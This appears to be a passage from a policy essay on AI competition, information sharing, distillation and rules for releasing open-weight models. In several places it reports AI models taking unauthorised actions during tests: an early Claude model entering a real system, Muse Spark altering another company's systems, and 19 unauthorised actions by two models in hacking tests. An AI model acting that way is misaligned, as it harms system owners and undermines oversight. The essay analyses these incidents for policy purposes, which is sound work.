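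The strongest case concerns a fourth break-in. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts before reporting the first three, but the search missed a set of files. The company found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a real system in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incident as serious. It also notified everyone affected. If Anthropic had not been preparing to share transcripts with METR, the owner of the system that Claude entered in January might have waited much longer to hear about it.

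## Does sharing between companies and between countries balance safety with innovation?

AI companies and governments share with one another as well as with the public. Companies can exchange warnings and test results without slowing innovation much. Sharing models makes AI cheaper and the market more competitive, but competition can leave a careful company less time for safety work. Researchers were debating that trade-off years before open-weight language models existed.

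### Why openness can tighten a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), used "openness" to mean that developers publish their code, algorithms and scientific insights as promptly as they can. He thought this might well speed up progress, because anyone can use a published algorithm at almost no cost and laboratories repeat less of each other's work. But a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to pay for them. Bostrom concluded that one developer's decision to publish more would probably speed up progress, while a rule that made everyone publish could speed it up or slow it down.

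He gave more weight to how openness narrows the gap between competitors. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. If the leader has built a very capable system and needs another six months to make it controllable, it can take that time with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system slower or weaker creates the same problem.

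Bostrom's six months were hypothetical, but testers have since measured a similar lag. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If the leading company paused development for six months, anyone might then be able to download a model about as good at hacking as its own. Openness is not the only reason competitors catch up, since they also hire each other's staff and buy the same chips.

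Bostrom wrote that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a developer's goals, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to hurry. He suggested that a developer could publish its research while dangerous systems are still far off and stop later, but then its early openness would not assure anyone that it would eventually share the benefits. He was undecided about whether developers should publish how capable their systems are, because doing so helps society prepare but makes matters worse in some models of a race.

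### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of these models, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

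Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Reducing safety helps a team less when the maximum capability, μ, is higher. Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score, which matters a great deal if capabilities differ by at most one point and much less if they can differ by four.

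Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

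ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

In the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, or every team knows everyone's. For two teams with e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
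| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

With μ at 4, the disaster is almost three times as likely when the teams know each other's capabilities as when they know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, which here means a capability below 2. A weak team can win only against another weak team, and the chance that both are weak is 25 per cent. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if its rival is less than one point behind, however strong they both are, and the chance of that is 44 per cent.

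Making capabilities public sometimes lowers the risk in this model. With half the enmity and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private. But the model suggests that, among bitter rivals, a company that publishes its test scores may make the race more dangerous.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, came to the opposite conclusion for many races between two hostile states. The assumption that makes the difference is that the highest score always wins. They replaced it with a chance of winning that grows with a state's lead:

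chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is what they call decisiveness. If one of two equally capable and equally safe states gives up a tenth of a point of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 55 per cent when m is 2, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect made m infinite, so the slightest lead was enough to win.

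In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, m measures how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. Public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. Public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but harder if they learn they are close. When m is low, a small lead improves the chance of winning only slightly, so close rivals have little reason to take risks, and the first effect is larger.

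A state that wrongly believes it is behind may hurry, as the United States did with its missile programme in the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. The Americans also hurried after the launch of Sputnik, but then they had public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

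A lead in today's AI market does not look very decisive, since the company with the second-best model still has customers, and they can switch again next month. If so, publishing capabilities probably does more to ease competition than to intensify it. That could change if AI systems took over most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise expect such publicity to help early in a race and to become dangerous near the end.

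In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's technology can cause one too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets less of the protection, so both invest less in safety. This extension fits AI better than the basic model does, because several companies already run powerful models at the same time, and anyone with the hardware can run a published one.

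A company may also want to know whether its rivals have stopped, not just how good their models are. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if, and only if, their rivals stop too. When they cannot observe one another clearly, each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. Sharing proof of a pause could therefore make a race safer even where sharing test scores would not.

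All these models assume that competitors act rationally, but real ones may not. In the models, a competitor that is losing badly gives up, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a real one may take more risks with safety instead.

### Sharing safety findings between companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used Anthropic's ordinary programming interface, so it never held the weights. OpenAI (2025) warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better and had designed the tests to be difficult.

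OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while the OpenAI models refused less often and invented more. A company that tested only its own models might have assumed that its rate of refusals or invented answers was normal.

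Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that some OpenAI models gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Models from both companies flattered users.

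It is less clear what changed as a result. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and it had launched GPT-5, which improved in several of these areas, before the results came out. It did gain some unfamiliar tests, such as whistleblowing scenarios. The exercise therefore confirmed known weaknesses more than it uncovered new ones. Such confirmation is still useful because a competitor has no reason to overlook a fault, although two companies about to publish reports on each other may both choose to be polite. Neither company had to give up any technology to take part.

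The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a more regular exchange. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models and ways around their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving a filter or designing a test. The Forum also set up legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

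By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. In May the Forum wrote that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples or figures. It could publish how many jailbreaks one member reported and another then blocked, and how long that took, without describing any of them.

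The claim is plausible because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a warning from one company can help the rest.

The bigger gap is that none of the leading Chinese publishers of open weights takes part. A warning would also help them less, since they cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a commercial advantage, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. This separation is reasonable for minor faults and near misses, but it also means the public learns very little from the exchange.

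In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Shared standards could stop companies from cutting safety to compete, which is the danger in the race models. But the three companies mostly sell closed models, and they could write standards that a publisher of open weights cannot meet.

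### What open models have done to prices and competition

A developer that publishes its model's weights lets competitors sell the same model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge for running language models, found that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Prices were already falling, so some of those cuts might have happened without the releases.

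The study also found that the market had become much less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. This market's score fell from 4,558, close to that of a market split equally between two companies, to 2,086, close to that of one split equally among five.

Customers were slow to switch to open models at first. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. According to MIT Sloan, closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of the tokens, even though open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on release and cost 87 per cent less to run.

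Usage has shifted since then. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models handled 56 per cent of all tokens in August 2026, their first majority, while the average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). On OpenRouter, Chinese models, many of them open, processed about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*).

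These figures overstate the change in the market as a whole. Developers who use such services can switch models easily and tend to compare prices. Tokens are also a poor measure of value. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* reports that AI agents sent 79 per cent of the service's tokens by November 2026, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Agents reread their own work many times during a task. A company might send a huge volume of routine work to a cheap open model and still spend most of its money on a closed one.

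*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that the pressure falls mainly on the price of the model itself, and less on the services that companies build around it. It cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. A company that earns its money mostly from selling access to a model could lose its profits before finding another source of income. According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed and open models form two markets growing at different speeds. Closed models already earn money from the most valuable office work, while open ones are spreading more slowly through the rest of the economy.

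Open models have therefore helped innovation, at least by making AI cheaper and giving customers more choice. The effect of this competition on safety is much harder to measure. Cheap models help small organisations defend their computers. But a company with lower profits may spend less on tests that its customers never see, and by Bostrom's argument it would probably also be less willing to pause.

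### Concentrated power and shared flaws

Supporters of open models often care more about power than about prices. If a few companies own all the advanced models, they decide who can use them and for what. An intrusion, a failure or a bad decision at one company then affects all its customers at once, which is what the signers of Nvidia's July letter meant by a single point of failure. When closed models' filters blocked Hugging Face's questions about an attack on the company, it could continue investigating because it had an open model.

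Elon Musk made a more ambitious version of the argument when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have "AI superpower".

Bostrom accepted that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but he doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check. Openness makes it easier for developers to build systems from the same template, and those systems may then all have the same flaw. Open models can therefore have a single point of failure too. A hidden fault in one of Alibaba's widely copied Qwen models could turn up in thousands of products, and Alibaba could not repair them.

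Free algorithms also give more influence to whoever owns the computers. Bostrom noted that this would tend to favour those who are already rich and powerful, though he thought a small group might still win if the last step depended on a clever idea rather than hardware. Hardware currently matters a great deal.

He worried most about technologies that make attack much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a destructive organism, the chance that somebody would release it would grow with the number of independent groups able to do so. Agreeing on limits would also be harder with more groups.

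Bostrom's reply is strong against the idea that spreading AI widely prevents catastrophes, but weaker against the complaint that a few companies could overcharge customers, cut them off or decide what they may ask. No one has to publish the very best model to address that complaint. An open model that is several months old gives most customers an alternative, limits what closed companies can charge, and can serve as a backup when a hosted service fails.

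### Distillation

Companies sometimes share their technology without wanting to. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a large number of requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't get the weights, but it does get good worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of expert time or computing power to produce.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American frontier companies warned the authorities about increasingly sophisticated distillation, and China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A company may be able to stop a rival from querying its model directly, but it is harder to stop the rival from buying other customers' conversations with the model.

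The American companies have a commercial complaint, because competitors can use their research without paying for it, but they also have a valid safety concern. A distilled model can have much of the original's skill without its filters, monitoring and account bans, which stay on the first company's servers. If the new developer then publishes the weights, everyone can use those capabilities sooner, and defenders have less time to prepare.

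Closed developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, so they are in a weak position to complain about ownership. That doesn't address the lost time, however.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the progress of open models comes from distillation. Similar answers from two companies' models don't prove copying, since both companies may have trained on the same public text. Some of the progress may also come from the real improvements in model design that Chinese developers have published. Stopping distillation would considerably lengthen the closed companies' lead if it accounts for most of the progress, but if it accounts for little, the drawbacks of the measures against it would outweigh their benefits.

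Those measures also make models harder to study. A company can hide its model's reasoning, limit how many requests a customer sends, and check customers' identities more strictly, but independent researchers need the same access that a distiller does. Hedlin's proposal that closed companies sell American open-weight developers the right to distill their models would partly avoid this problem. The seller could also require the buyer to test the new model and add safeguards, but once the buyer publishes the weights, nobody can hold later users to those terms.

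### Sharing between countries

Governments mostly share tests, money and access to hardware, and the tests have produced the clearest safety results so far. In November 2024 several countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes, and specialists from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore piloted joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A larger exercise in ten languages, led by Singapore in 2025, found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The models in both exercises had open weights, so institutes in different countries could test identical copies.

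The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was more directly useful to governments, because it measured how far an open Chinese model trailed the best American ones at hacking. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that a credible public test can also help by showing a government that its rival is further behind than it feared, although the test may instead show that the two are nearly level. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States relied on boasts and secret estimates of Soviet strength.

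A single institute can also produce important findings. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during hacking tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Because the institute had tested both companies' models, neither company could treat the problem as unique to its competitor.

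Four other initiatives share resources more than findings:

| Initiative | What it is meant to share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Commons, from the New Delhi summit of 2026 | Safety tools, benchmarks and good practice | Countries and developers that want to use them |
| Current AI, launched at the Paris summit of 2025 | Money for data, open tools and other public-interest projects | Researchers, non-profits and small developers |
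| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 | Experience, training and technology | Member countries, especially developing ones |
| Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 | Secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and data-centre equipment | Partner countries, among them Japan and South Korea |

The Trusted AI Commons is the most directly connected to safety. A country that cannot afford its own institute could use tests that others have written. But developers can also read a public benchmark and may tune their models to it, so the organisers would need to keep some questions secret.

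The fund Current AI began with pledges of about $400 million. Developing a single leading model can cost about as much, so the fund can't compete at the frontier. But it can pay for things that companies neglect, such as data in languages with few wealthy speakers. That would help innovation where those languages are spoken and involves little danger. It would also improve safety if developers used the data to test whether their models refuse harmful requests in those languages.

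China presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai, as a way to stop AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. Poorer countries have good reason to want what it offers. The safety of this sharing depends largely on whether members also receive help testing the models they adopt, because a ministry that installs a free model without the staff to evaluate it takes on the model's faults along with its benefits.

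Pax Silica is about hardware, and China is not a partner. Secure supplies of chips help the partners' companies to innovate. Supporters could also use Bostrom's reasoning to argue that a larger lead over China would give those companies more time for safety work, though the companies would have to use the time that way. But restricting a rival's hardware can have unintended effects. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the lower cost of training Chinese models to better design, not to cheaper computing, and suggests that American export controls may have pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient.

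Blocs can also increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous in every version of the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. Pax Silica may increase trust among its members while reducing trust between them and China. Joint safety tests by American and Chinese institutes would help counter that distrust without requiring either side to hand over chips or weights. The institutes could start with an open Chinese model, which both already have.

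## What rules could decide when a model's weights are released?

In most countries, a company doesn't need permission to publish a model's weights. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed rules that would change this. We can compare these rules by considering a model that trails the best closed models by four months and can turn published software flaws into working attacks once someone has removed its refusals. GLM-5.3 roughly fitted this description when CAISI tested it.

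| Rule | What happens to the model | Who could attack with it |
|---|---|---|
| No special limits | The developer publishes the weights whenever it likes | Anyone with the hardware, at once |
| Limits by country of origin | If the developer is Chinese, American agencies or companies may not use the model; if it is American, nothing changes | Anyone abroad, and anyone in the United States who ignores the rule |
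| Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models | Testers measure its abilities, and the developer publishes the weights only if it passes | Anyone, if it passes; otherwise only people who get past the safeguards on a hosted version |
| Staged release | Selected defenders get access first, then paying customers, and the public gets the weights once the evidence allows it | Few people at first, and anyone after the last stage |

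Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against special limits on the grounds that a healthy mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools widely and that export controls often miss their aims. It says governments should look more to the companies that provide access to models. Under this approach, hospitals and ransomware gangs would get the imagined model on the same day, and the gangs could probably use it sooner.

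A rule based on country of origin can treat two equally dangerous models differently. It could stop an American bank from using the imagined model to search its own code if the model came from Beijing, yet let a San Francisco developer publish the same model untested. Origin does matter for other reasons, since a buyer may fear a hidden backdoor or dependence on a foreign supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone carriers had bought because it was cheap and worked.

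If a model must pass a safety test before its weights are released, the result depends on the standard testers use. A model similar to one already openly available may pass if testers consider only the danger it adds, but may well fail if they set a fixed limit on danger.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the same tests should cover open and closed models, using Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that plan to exempt it from the same testing.

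Testing an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would be better than testing the safeguards themselves. A common objection to testing the safeguards is that it is pointless, because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safety features from closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them, but this reply is weak because a company that hosts fine-tuning can refuse to serve the altered copy.

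### The dispute of July 2026

American officials had considered limits on Chinese developers well before July. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding these firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

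*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of 20 July, reports that officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without an outright ban. They were considering regulatory pressure, limits on what government agencies may buy, and security warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List. Lawfare also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table".

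The Entity List probably would not keep Americans from using open weights. Z.ai is on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, but anyone can still download its model GLM-5.3.

The industry answered with Nvidia's open letter, which urged Washington not to restrict open models and presented them as a path to safety. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes how the refusal added to its isolation. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business.

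Amodei replied on 27 July, in the statement that Anthropic published, that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He proposed three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, so Amodei argues that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American ones.
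- **Action on distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Amodei wants policies that deter it on an industrial scale.
- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through tests for hacking, biology and alignment before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

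Only the testing requirement would determine whether the imagined model's weights are released. The other two would delay a Chinese developer from building it, but not an American one. They would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Amodei gives a different reason for them. He worries most about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, and such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

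### Why a ban on business use would miss malicious users

Amodei argues against banning American businesses from using Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban deters companies that fear fines and lawsuits, but a ransomware gang is already breaking the law and can download the weights from a site abroad and rent hardware under a false name.

A rule about which models American companies may use would not have affected the attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool, made for testing a network's defences, that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee presents the case as an early warning for the United States.

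But such a ban would affect defenders. A small American firm that searches its code with a cheap Chinese model would have to pay more for a closed one or search less. The ban might still protect the firm from faults in the Chinese model itself, but Amodei was discussing a different danger.

### What Washington has decided since

The administration has so far chosen neither a general ban nor compulsory tests. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to discuss a voluntary review of new models, as 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Government advisers told them that, for now, the review would not cover open weights.

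*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering models made by American companies, while MacCarthy thought it included Chinese models too. Outsiders could not check either account because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

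By 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Members of Congress had proposed narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers. The bill also covers "derivative models", so a contractor could not avoid the rule by fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

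These bills were not yet law in October, and they would not stop private companies from using Chinese models in their other work. Even an honest contractor would have difficulty tracing derivatives, because a model can pass through several products without anyone recording its origin.

The government has gone further on chips. Chinese companies could get round the export ban by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, effective immediately. Overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing requirements.

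Companies have done much of the work against distillation themselves. In October Anthropic said it had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that Anthropic acknowledged some disruption to legitimate users. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both clampdowns as a serious threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. The clampdowns may slow the development of new Chinese models but will not stop those already published from working.

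### Staged and tiered release

Four days after Amodei's statement, Thinking Machines Lab proposed a way to publish powerful models gradually. To judge whether a model is safe, the company first asks what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It then asks whether the outside world is ready, for example whether organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built defensive tools with AI.

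The company lists three options between keeping a model private and publishing its weights: monitored access through a programming interface, hosted fine-tuning, and access for vetted defenders. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It might withhold the imagined model's weights while software makers used a hosted version to find and repair flaws, then publish the weights once the main repairs were in place. A model too dangerous to publish today could therefore become safe enough to publish later without the model changing.

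The company admits that although defenders learn by working with capable models, each wider group of users includes more people who might misuse them. It also warns that the stages must move quickly, or the lessons will be out of date. Inkling was not a hard test of the scheme, because the company judged it unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model in full only if the risk stays acceptable after other people have removed its safeguards or retrained it. Developers release yellow models in stages or with restrictions, and suspend the release of red models until they have evaluated them again.

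Developers draw the lines between zones by weighing three things against society's ability to withstand harm: what the model makes possible, who might misuse it, and where people might run it. They should be stricter with open weights than with a hosted model of the same ability, because they can't control where people run the model after release. Including society's defences is sensible but hard to do for open weights, which reach every country at once, because a model that is tolerable for a country with well-funded hospitals and banks may be dangerous for one without them.

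Concordia AI and Z.ai cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Security partners examined the model before Z.ai published its weights. But Z.ai was judging its own product, and a staged release does little more than delay publication unless the model must meet a demanding condition before the last stage.

*Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes giving people outside AI companies more say in release decisions. They point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. They want government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Security agencies could contribute classified evidence, which the institutes would turn into guidance that others can use. In their view, formal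 international standards would be better still, but take too long to write.

For a model that crosses a threshold but has clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with the model without receiving its weights. The sandbox seems much safer, because a single careless or dishonest researcher could make a restricted download public. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open.

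The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering closed developers protection from antitrust law, which the leading American companies want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, companies that use this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases instead of relying on Chinese ones. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve doubtful models, so they would need the freedom to delay a release.

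### What happens if a decision is wrong

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Axios reported that the White House had flagged a security vulnerability and that Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The models became available again on 1 July.

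Whoever was right about the vulnerability, the mistake could be corrected because Anthropic could stop serving the models and later restore them. If the models were not dangerous, withdrawing them deprived customers of nearly three weeks of use. No order could have withdrawn GLM-5.3 this way once its weights were public. Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that only "ecosystem-level responses" remain if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone. These could include removing copies from hosting sites, warning likely victims and repairing the software at risk.

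This difference is a reason to wait before publishing, and a rough calculation shows for how long. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 4 per cent chance that the tests missed a serious danger, which would do 100 units of harm once the weights were public. Withholding the weights costs users one unit a month. If a period of hosted use would reveal half of such mistakes in time to withdraw the model, waiting saves

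0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 units

on average, so it is worthwhile if the period is shorter than two months. A two-week delay like Z.ai's costs only about half a unit. With these numbers, it is worthwhile if two weeks of hosted use would reveal at least one such mistake in eight.

The ability to withdraw a model also has drawbacks. A government can use it by mistake or for political reasons. It also disrupts users. Everyone who relied on Fable 5 had to find an alternative on 12 June, while people running their own copy of an open model could carry on working.

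### The law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, mainly preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

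The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model four months behind the frontier would probably exceed that threshold, so its developer would have to evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if the developer planned to publish the weights.

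Because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the EU's code of practice also encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand, as Özcan and colleagues explain. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before a release, but it lets the European Commission ask them to withdraw or recall a model. That would achieve little once thousands of people had copies.

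In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that it gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. The order also leaves NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, with only a consultative role.

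The threshold for covered models is secret, though it depends on their hacking ability. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies cannot realistically refuse if the White House sees a risk to national security. Yet the framework that followed the order leaves out open weights. This omission is hard to justify on safety grounds, because 30 days' notice is most valuable before an open-weight release, which nobody can undo.

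China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so they may not apply to a developer that only uploads weights to a foreign website.

A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has also issued a safety framework. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, it recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. China may be more willing to restrict releases for strategic reasons, since it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

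### Enforcing a rule across borders

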